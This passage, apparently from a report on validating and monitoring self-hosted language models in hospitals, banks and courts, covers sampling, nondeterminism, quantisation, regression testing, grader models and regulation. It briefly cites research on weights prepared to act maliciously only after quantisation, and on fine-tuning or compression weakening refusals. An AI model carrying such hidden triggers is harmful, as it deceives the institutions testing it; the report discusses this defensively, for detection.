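where *T* is the temperature. When two tokens' scores differ by 1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, and 5.3 times as likely at 0.6. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens altogether.

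Moonshot AI enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when Kimi reasons before answering. DeepSeek recommends a lower temperature for R1, so a hospital that replaced R1 with Kimi and kept its old settings would run Kimi outside Moonshot AI's recommendation. To detect this, a tester should record the settings the server applied to each request, because a chat application can override the server's defaults.

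The context limit is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Operators sometimes set it lower than the model allows to save memory, and some software then cuts off the rest of a long file without warning. A tester can detect this by putting a distinctive fact on the last page of a long record and asking the model for it. According to Enda and colleagues, Hokkaido's platform gives the model the full text of an attachment if it fits and otherwise requires the model to open the file with its tools. This design keeps the model from answering from a fragment as if it had read everything.

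Hokkaido also added a small draft model that proposes the next few tokens, which Kimi K2.6 then checks all at once. This increased single-user speed from 80 to between 119 and 129 tokens a second. It should not change answer quality, because the software discards any proposal that the large model's calculation does not support. But a programming error could still affect quality, so a tester should run the same questions with the draft model on and off and compare both the answers and the speed.

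### Identical requests with different answers

The same request can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 comes to 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. If it starts with 0.0016 + 1, both small numbers are rounded away and the result is exactly 1.

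The order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. In a study quoted by Willison, the company Thinking Machines Lab names the changing load on the server as the main reason answers vary. A nurse can therefore get a different answer to the same question at a busy hour, although nobody has changed the system. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers.

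Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 configurations that differed only in the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. In one example, the model assigned "know" a 49.8% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.9%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from that word on.

Across the configurations, the standard deviation of a small distilled R1 model's accuracy was 9 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics competition and 1 point on a set of 500 easier questions. Published scores from small tests are therefore much less reliable than those from large ones. Calculating with 32-bit numbers nearly removed the variation but takes more computing power.

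Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times under each set of conditions. At a temperature of zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time. On questions about company filings, a 70-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs in 75% of runs, and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model did so in 12.5%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated tasks better.

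That conclusion is doubtful, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and small models are not always consistent either. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model still varied in just under a tenth of repeated outputs.

Exact repetition is also a stricter standard than most institutions need. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs need to match only in properties that affect the process. Two discharge summaries can use different words but must give the same dose. Khatchadourian and Franco similarly count a change only if the cited sources differ or a number moves by more than 5%. A bank might want a tighter limit for a borrower's debts.

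An institution that needs identical outputs can use a special mode of SGLang that makes the model's output fully repeatable but adds about 34% to the processing time, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that methods of this kind can still give different results on a different type of processor. A hospital that replaces its server should therefore expect some answers to change.

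### Documents and tools

No general test covers an institution's own documents. In Hokkaido's test of document access, the model answered no questions correctly when the keyword search missed every relevant passage. Even with every relevant passage, it answered only 12 of 32 filtering and counting questions correctly. A tester should therefore score the search and the answer separately, since a better search would fix only the errors caused by missing passages.

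The model's score on these questions also depended on its tools. It got 74% right when it could only search and read documents, and 91% when it could only run small programs on the files. The order of search results can also vary between runs, especially if two passages are equally relevant. Khatchadourian and Franco fixed the order by sorting passages first by relevance, then by their section in the company filing, then by passage number.

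### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse some harmful requests. Fine-tuning on hospital letters changes the same weights that produce these refusals, so it can make the model refuse less reliably even if the letters contain nothing harmful. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite Chen and colleagues, who found that quantisation can also undermine safety training, about as much as deliberate fine-tuning attacks do.

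Twagirayezu and Mitra gave their five models 450 harmful medical requests. At full precision, the models refused between 10% and 75% of them. Meditron, a model with extra medical training, had the lowest rate. That training may not be the cause, because Meditron's builders started from a model without chat training, which may never have learned to refuse. A proper test would compare the same chat model before and after fine-tuning.

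The effect of compression is clearer because each compressed model was compared with its full-precision version. At four bits, the smaller Qwen2.5 refused 18% fewer requests than at full precision, but its scores on medical questions barely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. A hospital that fine-tunes or compresses a model should test the original and modified versions with the same harmful requests. It should also include legitimate questions about overdoses or abuse, because a model that refuses those is of little use in an emergency department.

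Fine-tuning can also improve one medical skill while weakening another. When Twagirayezu and Mitra fine-tuned compressed models to restore lost accuracy, scores recovered on one set of examination questions but fell further on another, MedQA. The hospital therefore has to retest tasks that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

### Checking weights and software

An institution should first check that its files are the ones the developer released. It can do this with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different checksum. The institution compares its checksum with the one the developer published, preferably taken from a separate source, because an attacker who replaces a file on a website may also be able to replace the checksum next to it. The developer's checksum can't verify a version that a volunteer has compressed, because compression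 changes the file. It is safer to download the original weights and compress them in-house.

A file can match its published checksum and still contain a model that doesn't work. Patodiya tested 305 official files from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found seven that each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. All seven were small models compressed to two or three bits. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and the weights in the rebuilt files matched exactly, so the compression had ruined the models, not damage or tampering. A test of 15 easy tasks, which typically takes 30 seconds, identified all seven.

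Tampering can be harder to find. Patodiya cites research showing that attackers can prepare weights to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantisation, so testing only the original file would miss it. A good defence is to get the weights from the developer and test the quantised version that will run, though no set of tests can rule out every hidden trigger.

A model download can also contain program code. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) gives a command for starting Kimi K3 that includes an option to let this code run on the server. An institution that uses this option should review the code, keep a fixed copy and block the server's internet access, as Bonn does.

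An institution should record a checksum for every file in the download, not only for the weights. Moonshot AI fixed Kimi K2's template problem by changing a configuration file, so a hospital that had downloaded the model earlier would still have the faulty template, even though its weights were correct. Checksums for the weights alone would not reveal this.

The software that serves a model needs security patches, especially if outsiders can reach it. Patodiya cites a survey that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language model services open to the public internet. Isolation tests like Bonn's do not cover the model's answers, so an institution also has to check whether a patch has changed them.

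### A test set to rerun after changes

None of these experiments compares discharge summaries, credit memos or court summaries from a published test with those from an institution's own installation. A small general loss gives some reason to hope that such tasks will also suffer little, but the institution still needs direct evidence. It can get much of this evidence by keeping a fixed collection of cases, called a regression test set, and rerunning it after a change to see whether anything has become worse.

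For a hospital that drafts discharge summaries, the set could contain:

- ordinary cases from each ward, in realistic proportions;
- difficult cases, such as very long records, poor scans and contradictory notes;
- questions about local documents, including some that the documents do not answer;
- every serious failure that staff have reported, with the original input;
- harmful requests that the model should refuse and similar ones that it should answer.

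Doctors write down in advance what each summary must contain, such as the diagnosis, the doses and the follow-up date. Software can then check these facts after every change to the installation. It will miss invented details that nobody anticipated, so doctors still have to read a sample of the new drafts and every draft in which a listed fact has changed.

The scoring software needs testing as well. In Hokkaido, GLM-5.1 scored only 43% on a mathematics test because, in 127 of 250 cases, it left out the box that the grading program required around the answer. The last number in the answer was correct in 115 of those cases, and counting them as correct would have raised the score to 89%.

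#### Setting the pass mark

The institution first has to know how much results vary when nothing changes. Moonshot AI ran its tool test several times on its own service. The service scored 84% on average against its own earlier results, so Moonshot AI accepted 80% from other operators. A hospital can run its test set several times before the first change. Repeating the tests also helps find faults that appear only in some runs.

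After a change, the hospital counts how many cases became worse and how many became better. If the change had no real effect, a case that differed would be equally likely to go either way. With *n* changed cases, the chance that at least *b* of them became worse is then

*P* = [C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. If six cases became worse and two better, the chance is 14%, which could easily be bad luck. If eight became worse and one better, it is 2%, and the hospital should investigate before it installs the change. Some failures need a stricter rule. A wrong dose that staff have already reported once should block the change if it appears again, whatever the other results.

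#### Recording the configuration

A test result is useful later only if the hospital knows exactly what it tested. The model card that Nahm and colleagues propose covers the weights, quantisation and hardware. The hospital should add the checksums of all model files, the serving software's version and start command, the template, sampling settings, context limit, prompts, tools and the version of the document collection. Khatchadourian and Franco save much of this automatically with every run, including which passages the model received. An auditor can then reconstruct an answer months later, even if the documents have changed.

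#### When to rerun

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model, fine-tuning or different quantisation | The whole set, with a new expert review of each task |
| New serving software, processor, template or sampling settings | The whole set, with expert review of the drafts that changed |
| Different context limit or draft model | The whole set, with extra long records |
| New prompt for one task | All cases for that task |
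| New documents, search software or tools | Questions about local documents and all tasks that use the tools |
| Security patch outside the serving software | Isolation tests and a short selection of cases |

The hospital may need to install an urgent security patch for the serving software before it can run the whole test set. It could first run the cases that failed in the past and a few from each task, which takes minutes if software checks the answers. It could then install the patch, switch off the riskiest functions and run the remaining cases over the following days, leaving those functions off until it has the results. It should keep the unpatched version to reproduce earlier answers, but on a machine that other systems cannot reach.

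## Who notices failures after the model is in use

A regression test set shows whether a change to the installation has made the answers worse, but some problems arise without any such change. According to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring AI devices in use, performance can decline because of shifts in patients, clinical practice, data, guidelines or user behaviour. The agency adds that tests on past cases can provide a baseline but do not predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change.

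### What can change around a fixed model

Every downloaded model is "locked", meaning that it does not update itself. This removes one cause of failure but leaves several others. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that locked models may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale, MedTech Dive reports.

A model can start to fail when it is used for a new kind of patient or customer. A hospital that validated a tool for writing discharge summaries on its surgical wards may later offer it to a geriatric ward, where records are longer and patients take more drugs. The summaries will still read well, but they may leave more out. The monitoring that bank supervisors recommend in SR 26-2 should catch the same problem when a bank takes on new kinds of borrowers.

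Documents and prompts change too. In the trade magazine 24x7, Arnett quotes Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich, who warns that document search "can fail silently" and that the document collection can be incomplete or out of date. If a hospital revises its antibiotic guideline but leaves the old file in the collection, the model may accurately quote outdated advice. Staff also write their own prompts. Boston Children's Hospital gives them a library of about 450 prompts to copy and adapt, and nobody is likely to rerun a test set each time someone adapts one.

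Users may also use a tool for purposes it wasn't intended for, or stop checking its output. Busch worries more about omissions than invented content, because a summary that leaves out a lung nodule is still coherent and gives the reader no reason to suspect a gap. A doctor can find the omission only by reading the original report, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### The assistant in Brussels

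The best evidence on whether staff report such failures comes from Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that staff open inside the hospital's patient record software, which is made by the American company Epic. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters. The hospital runs the model at eight-bit precision on its own $400,000 server, which also does other work. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for a smaller model would cost less than $50,000.

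For each question, the software gives the model the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, along with up to 20 documents from the hospital's record. It can also fetch the ten most recent letters and reports from a regional network, and search hospital procedures and medical literature. Each answer lists its sources so that the doctor can open them. An installation can get worse by itself, for example when newer letters push an important older one out of the ten most recent.

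Before a new model goes live, the team tests it on medical examination questions and the hospital's own tasks. Selected doctors then try it in their daily work for a fixed period, and the hospital adopts or rejects it on their advice.

#### From 28 doctors to 1,028 users

The month-long pilot involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant daily and five gave up after trying it. For most of the month it could search only the hospital's own clinical documents, so the pilot tested the complete system for about a week. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and Griot and colleagues report on its use from 8 May to 13 October 2025.

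| | Pilot | General use |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Five months |
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Answers rated by users | 47 (5.8%) | 190 (under 1%) |
| Positive and negative ratings | 25 and 22 | 90 and 100 |

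In general use, 561 people (54.6%) used the assistant at least once a week. Griot and colleagues stress that they used it mainly to find and summarise information. But 11% of conversations were for decision support. That is 1,643 conversations, compared with 121 about diagnosis in the pilot. Saint-Luc had notified the Belgian medicines agency of the assistant as an in-house medical device. A hospital that had approved the same software only for text support, as Bonn did, would have to treat many of these conversations as outside the approved purpose.

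#### What the ratings reveal

The pilot produced few ratings, but they were useful. Sixteen of the 22 negative ratings included a reason, most commonly an omission (six ratings). One complaint about missing pathology results led to the discovery of a fault in how the hospital had indexed them. The doctor could notice that the results were missing only because they expected to see them.

Only one doctor reported that the assistant had invented information. It had written that palliative care was under consideration, which was true but not in the record. A positive rating did not prove that an answer was correct, since at least two of the 25 positive ratings came with a comment describing a mistake, such as a wrong account of an eye operation.

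Users rated answers much less often in general use than in the pilot. Griot and colleagues suggest that this was because the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching. Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers to about 0.5%, so a manager who looked only at the volume of complaints could conclude that the assistant had improved fivefold. But the share of ratings that were negative rose slightly, from 47% to 53%, although with so few ratings the rise could be due to chance.

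The whole hospital produced about four negative ratings a week. If a fault doubled that to eight, managers would have trouble recognising the fault, because with an average of four or five negative ratings a week, eight or more would occur by chance about once in 13 weeks. Griot and colleagues doubt that a hospital can supervise such a system through voluntary ratings. They propose checking a systematic sample of conversations, or using a second model to detect unsafe or inconsistent answers.

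### What privacy and labour rules leave measurable

Both proposals require someone to look at conversations that contain patients' data and show how employees work. Saint-Luc limited this even in its own study, to protect patients' anonymity. The software that sorted the pilot conversations by purpose read only each conversation's first message and automatically generated title, so it counted a doctor who asked for a summary and then for a diagnosis as someone who wanted a summary. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that conversations sometimes changed purpose, so their figures may understate how often doctors asked for diagnostic help.

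The hospital in Bonn has stricter rules. Its works council bars it from using usage statistics to monitor employees, and it may keep chats for at most 30 days. Nowak and colleagues could still record the system's performance, including a median wait of about three seconds for the first word. Such measurements would help detect an overloaded server but wouldn't show whether a summary was wrong.

The works council has good reason for its ban. A record of which radiologists use the tool, and how much they correct, could easily end up in a performance review. Staff who feared this might avoid the tool or make pointless edits, which would also make the data less reliable. A hospital can learn a lot without tracking individuals, though it should first agree on the measures with staff representatives.

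| Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Does the software run properly? | Response times, error messages and load |
| Has the kind of use changed? | Requests per template for a whole department |
| Are the drafts accurate? | Expert review of a random sample, without users' names |
| Do staff still find errors? | Share of critical errors left in signed documents, for a whole department |

The 30-day limit means reviewers must work quickly. Saint-Luc's project team triages reported incidents continuously and reviews them all at a monthly meeting. In Bonn, the chat behind a complaint could be gone before such a meeting, especially if the doctor took a week or two to report it. Reviewers can still track trends by recording the date, task, software version and type of error, without any patient data. Adding a serious failure to the regression test set is harder, because the test needs the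 original input. The hospital would have to get permission to keep that input or write a fictional case that causes the same mistake.

### Ways to find errors that nobody reports

#### Expert review of a sample

Experts who compare a random sample of outputs with the original records can find omissions as well as invented details. Arnett describes a trial, reported in a paper Busch co-wrote, in which a language model simplified cancer patients' CT reports. Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. Patients read the simplified reports faster and understood them better, so patient satisfaction would have been a poor measure of accuracy.

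Review after launch can use smaller samples than validation because its purpose is to detect a change. Suppose 1% of a hospital's drafts had critical errors at validation, and doctors now check 80 random drafts a month, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes each. The hospital investigates if three or more contain critical errors. If the true rate is still 1%, this happens by chance in about 5% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, it happens in about 77% of months, so the hospital will probably notice within two months. A rise to 2% would usually go undetected for much longer.

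That much work is reasonable for one important task but not for ten, so the hospital could concentrate on the tasks with the most serious consequences. It should keep the sample random, because reviewers who pick suspicious drafts will find more errors but won't learn how common errors are.

#### A second model as grader

Stanford Medicine in California has one of the most detailed published examples of automated grading. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Stanford built the system itself but pays outside companies for access to the models, so it is not self-hosted. Stanford still faces the same monitoring problem as hospitals that run their own models, because it decided how to use them.

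Stanford's software cuts each summary into short passages and searches the patient's record for the most similar text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record supports every fact in the passage. It labels an unsupported claim a hallucination if it has no basis in the record, or an inaccuracy if it contradicts the record.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
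|---|---|---|
| Summaries graded | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The 719 summaries came from a 10% sample of conversations. User feedback was much more favourable. Only about 5% of users left any, but 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Both results can hold because a summary with a wrong date can still be useful. Not every unsupported claim is a critical error, either. Manual review of the pilot errors found mostly mistakes in the order of events, numbers and who had done what, and their importance to a patient would range from slight to great.

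Gemini, the grader, can wrongly count a claim as a hallucination if the search misses the passage that supports it. The method also checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot detect omissions, which were the most common complaint in Brussels.

Shah and colleagues also tested software that sorted users' questions by type of task. In a sample of 100 questions, two clinicians agreed with its medical categories 73.5% of the time on average and with its language categories 69.5% of the time. This is a good reason to test any automatic judge before relying on it, although it doesn't measure how well Gemini grades facts.

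A hospital can correct for a grader's mistakes if experts first check a sample of both flagged and unflagged drafts. Suppose the grader catches a share *c* of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags a share *a* of the good ones. If it flags a share *f* of all drafts, the true share of faulty drafts is about

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

If a grader catches 80% of faulty drafts, wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and flags 14% of all drafts, then about 5.7% of drafts are faulty. Among 1,000 drafts, it would flag about 46 of the 57 faulty ones and 94 good ones. Two-thirds of the flags would be false, and doctors who had to deal with them would probably start ignoring them. Such a grader is better suited to tracking the overall rate of faulty drafts and choosing extra cases for expert review than to interrupting doctors.

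A hospital that keeps its patient data in-house has to run the grader there too. This takes computing power, but it lets the hospital keep the grader on the same version, so that a rise in the flag rate can't be due to a change in the grader. The grader should be a different model from the one that writes the drafts, since a model may overlook its own typical mistakes.

#### Correction rates

Correction rates are easier to collect because they come from work that staff already do. In one of Stanford's automated tasks, a model flags patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags they assessed. In another, which looks for surgical patients who need extra medical support, they agreed with 77.9%. These figures measure how many flags were useful but not how many suitable patients the model missed, because clinicians only assess the patients it flags.

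When doctors make fewer corrections to AI-drafted text, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. Shah and colleagues expect users to check AI-generated text less as they get used to it, and recommend measuring how often they open the source documents. A hospital with Bonn's rules could probably collect such figures only for a whole department, if at all.

Expert review can resolve the ambiguity if the reviewers see both the draft and the signed version. Suppose the reviewers find 15 critical errors in 300 drafts, and nine of them remain in the signed versions, so the doctors removed 40%. If the doctors remove only 20% a year later, they are probably checking less carefully, even if the drafts are no worse. A bank can compare draft credit memos with the versions its analysts sign in the same way. With only 15 errors, though, the percentage is very uncertain,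 so the institution should combine several months of reviews before blaming anyone.

#### Checks on the incoming data

Stanford also looks for problems before the text reaches the model. For its fixed tasks, it keeps a set of patients with answers that clinicians have checked. It periodically extracts some of these patients' records again and compares them with the original data. A difference can reveal that a database connection has failed or that a department now documents something differently. Saint-Luc could have found its missing pathology results this way without waiting for a complaint.

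### Incident reports without a manufacturer

Some failures are still found only when a doctor, nurse or patient notices them, and what happens next depends on who made the tool. In the United States, medical device manufacturers have to report adverse events to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database. Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and the injury reports normally go to the manufacturer. A tool that a hospital built itself may not count as a medical device, depending on its purpose.

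| | Manufacturer's device in the US | Hospital's own tool outside device law |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates complaints | Manufacturer | Usually the team that built the tool |
| Who has to tell the regulator | Manufacturer, and the hospital in serious cases | Often nobody |
| How other hospitals find out | FDA database and notices from the manufacturer | Only if the hospital tells them |
| Who corrects the fault | Manufacturer, for all its customers | Hospital, for itself |

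The manufacturers' reporting system is not well suited to AI. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) criticises the reporting form for having categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for AI-specific problems. The association suggests recording whether the algorithm is stable and whether the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. These details would help explain why, for example, a summary omitted a diagnosis. Someone must also recognise that the software contributed to the harm before they can report it, which is difficult when the error is a fact missing from the patient's record.

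Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has commissioned ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, to build a central system for tracking devices. If the system covers only the more than 1,600 AI devices now authorised, it will miss most tools that hospitals build on downloaded models.

In the EU, the exemption for in-house devices requires a hospital to review its clinical experience with the device and correct problems, but does not require it to warn other hospitals. National law can add reporting duties. At Saint-Luc, staff can attach a reason and a comment to each rating, and the project team prioritizes serious problems such as wrong clinical reasoning. This is a sensible way to improve the assistant, but the team that built it also decides which complaints are serious, so a hospital should send a copy of each serious report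 to its patient safety department.

Griot and colleagues published every rating and comment from their pilot, with personal details removed. Another hospital that runs Qwen3 can use them to check whether its own installation also seems to confuse preventive and therapeutic uses of blood thinners, which require different doses. Hospitals running the same model could regularly exchange such records at little cost, without waiting for a regulator to decide whether their tools are devices.

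### What hospitals and vendors told the FDA

In a consultation that closed on 1 December 2025, the FDA asked how organisations measure the performance of AI devices, what prompts them to investigate further and how they divide the work between experts and software. The consultation drew more than 100 comments. Hospitals and vendors agreed that oversight should depend on risk, but disagreed about who should do more.

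The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wants vendors to be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell. It argues that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in systems they cannot inspect, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for continuous monitoring. It asks the FDA to set standards for vendors that cover performance measures, thresholds for further investigation and what vendors must tell users. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors, not clinicians, to do the monitoring.

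Device makers think the existing rules are enough. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade group AdvaMed opposes new frameworks specifically for AI and prefers manufacturers' existing quality management systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out that these systems already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, adds that manufacturers collect device logs.

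The vendors are right that a second set of procedures would take up staff time and might not find more errors. But complaint handling depends on people complaining, and users in Brussels rated fewer than one answer in a hundred. The rules would protect patients better if they also required manufacturers to check a sample of outputs.

The American Hospital Association does not discuss hospitals that build their own tools on open weights. If a seller must answer for a tool's performance because it made the tool, a hospital that builds one should answer for it on the same grounds. The association also asks the FDA to exempt clinical decision support that falls outside the legal definition of a device, partly because hospitals often need such tools for only a few months. Short use is a fair reason to object to lengthy paperwork, but a tool can harm patients in its first week, and many hospital-built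 tools would probably fall under the exemption.

Other respondents focused more on what hospitals and patients can contribute. AMIA (2025), the association of American medical informatics specialists, wants continuous monitoring for drift to be standard practice, with oversight by committees in each institution and shared reporting of results. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, told the FDA that patients experience AI failures as extra visits, extra tests and unexplained changes to their care. A hospital could look for these in the complaints it receives, including from patients who do not know it uses a language model.

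The FDA said from the start that the consultation did not propose any new policy. In August 2026 it opened another, on generative AI devices, which covers monitoring after launch as well as risk assessment and testing before sale (FDA, 2026). That consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the agency's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, but wants to exclude software that is not legally a device. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

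## Whether courts validate models when no regulator requires it

Most courts have no outside supervisor comparable to a bank examiner, who can ask to see a bank's test results, or the FDA, which can ask device makers how they monitor their products. This is because judges must be free from government pressure when they decide cases, and a ministry that controlled the software they use to read case files could influence which facts they notice. Courts are therefore a good test of whether institutions validate models when no outside body can require it.

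Judges face other checks: lawyers who know the case have a strong motive to look for mistakes in a judgment, and the losing party can often appeal. But a higher court reviews the judgment, not the summary that a model wrote for the judge. If the summary leaves out an argument, the party may notice that the judge ignored it without learning that software was the cause. Appeals also don't show how often summaries leave out arguments.

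### Orange County's translation tool

The Superior Court of Orange County, California, built the Court Application for Translation (CAT) to translate court documents into Spanish and Vietnamese. Runyon's *AI in court translation* describes it as an on-premises system behind the court's firewalls, "powered by Microsoft Azure". The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* describes it as a customised version of Azure's translator. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)*, by Sanchez and Howard (2025), two of the court's managers, instead presents it as a large language model that they compared with Azure's translator. They do not name the model, so it is unknown whether its weights are open. It is also unclear how much of CAT runs on the court's own machines, since Azure is mainly a cloud service.

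The court began with brochures and video scripts, where mistakes do less harm than in case documents, and tested the translations in several ways.

| Test | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's word overlap with reference translations (0–100) | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Score from a language model that compared 400 items with official translations (1–5) | New model 3.85, Azure 3.58 | Not reported |
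| Score from a certified translator who did not know which system wrote the text (1–5) | New model 3.75, Azure 2.80 | Not reported |
| Certified translators' verdict on CAT's output | 80% usable as it was, 17% with minor errors, 3% with major errors | 57% usable as it was, 39% with minor errors, 4% with major errors |

The blind comparison is good evidence that the new model writes better Spanish than Azure's translator. But the scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so a fluent translation with the wrong hearing date could still have scored five. The last row of the table is more useful because it counts major errors, although the published figures omit the number of documents.

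The court then took a much riskier step by using CAT in dependency cases, which decide whether a child can safely stay with their parents. The reports in these cases often exceed 75 pages, and interpreters had been translating them aloud, which took hours. The court planned to try CAT in mid-September 2025 on one type of report in one courtroom. Then it ran short of interpreters, and on 21 August it introduced CAT for all reports in all dependency courtrooms.

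Sanchez and Howard report that the court had trained CAT on sample reports and checked the translations, but they give no scores for them. Results for short documents are a poor guide here. Suppose the documents in the earlier review averaged two pages, 3% of them had a major error, and errors were spread evenly over the pages. The chance of at least one major error in a 75-page report would then be

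1 − 0.97<sup>37.5</sup> ≈ 68%.

The real figure could be much lower if the reports use simpler language or the court has improved the tool. But a pilot in one courtroom would have produced some evidence.

The early launch may still have been the right decision, because a hearing may have to wait for a translation while a family remains separated. A hospital short of staff could face the same choice, but unlike the hospital, the court had no outside supervisor who could have asked it to check, say, every tenth report until it had measured the error rate. The managers list "critical testing" among the lessons they learned.

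### The German judiciary's language model

In Germany, the justice ministries of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are developing a language model for judges, known by its German initials GSJ, with the University of Cologne and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The project involves self-hosting an open-weight model. TUM's *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)* explains that court files contain personal data that the courts cannot give to outside AI companies, so the model has to run on the justice administrations' own computers. This rules out the commercial models that lawyers mostly use.

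About 30 judges helped choose the tasks for the software, which is meant to draft a judgment's statement of facts, create a timeline of events, and put the two sides' claims side by side. The justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia says in *Wie ist der aktuelle Stand bei KI-Themen in der Justiz NRW?* (2026), a report to the state parliament, that the project has about 10,000 real files on traffic and tenancy disputes. Six law graduates are marking up files to show how a judge works through a case.

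By April 2026, TUM had combined a prototype with a large open-weight model and demonstrated it to the project partners on real files. The ministry calls the first results promising but gives no figures and does not name the model. Training of the judiciary's own model, also on an open-weight base, could not start until the team had checked the software that removes names from the files. The project was behind the schedule in the contract that the ministry had sent to the state parliament, the Landtag NRW, which planned for a model to be tried out in the first three quarters of 2026.

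The researchers publish tests, but not yet of the finished tool. TUM lists a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, another for timelines, and a study of the errors models make when the answer depends on which version of a statute applied at the time. Other courts can use this work to compare models, but it cannot replace a count of critical errors in drafts from real files. The team is well placed to make that count because it has the files and lawyers to read them. The partners could publish it in the final report that the contract requires.

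#### Other German projects

*Grundlagenpapier 2026*, an April 2026 position paper by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, lists more than 60 digital projects in the courts. In one, the higher regional court in Koblenz is testing a service that transcribes recorded dictation with Whisper, an open-weight speech recognition model from OpenAI, running on a court server. Judges can check the text fairly easily because they know what they dictated.

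Lower Saxony's MAKI is riskier because it answers questions about case files, groups similar cases and suggests a template for the decision. Several courts have been piloting it since late 2024. Neither the presidents nor the ministry names the underlying model, so whether that model is open-weight is unknown. The overview has columns for each project's status and purpose but none for its accuracy.

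Courts in Baden-Württemberg have used a program called JANO since December 2025 to remove personal details from civil judgments before publication. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports that tools of this kind have found more of these details than manual processing did. That is encouraging, but a court also needs to know how many names remain. Accuracy matters even in this routine task because a single missed name can identify a victim, which is much more harmful than hiding a word needlessly. It is also unknown which models these tools use.

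### France and South Korea

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, argued in an April 2025 report that tools it develops itself cost much less than those from contractors and are easier to adapt, because technical staff and lawyers work together. Tools built in-house don't necessarily use open-weight models, and whether the court's tools do is unknown. A working group at the French justice ministry recommended buying licences for AI legal research in 2025 and introducing dedicated tools for 12 priority uses from 2026, according to the Ministère de la Justice. French judges may therefore end up with both purchased and in-house software.

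Ho and Martin (2026) report in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a language model specialised in sentencing and trained on internal court data. The project cost more than $7 million. They do not say whether the model started from an open-weight one. Sentencing is one of the hardest uses to validate, because past sentences cannot be assumed to be correct. A model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any unfair differences between defendants.

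It is easier to find out that a court has a tool than how well the tool works. The CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, has catalogued 176 digital tools for the justice system, mostly European, including 51 added in 2025. This growth is evidence that tools are being adopted, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has tested them.

### The rules courts make for themselves

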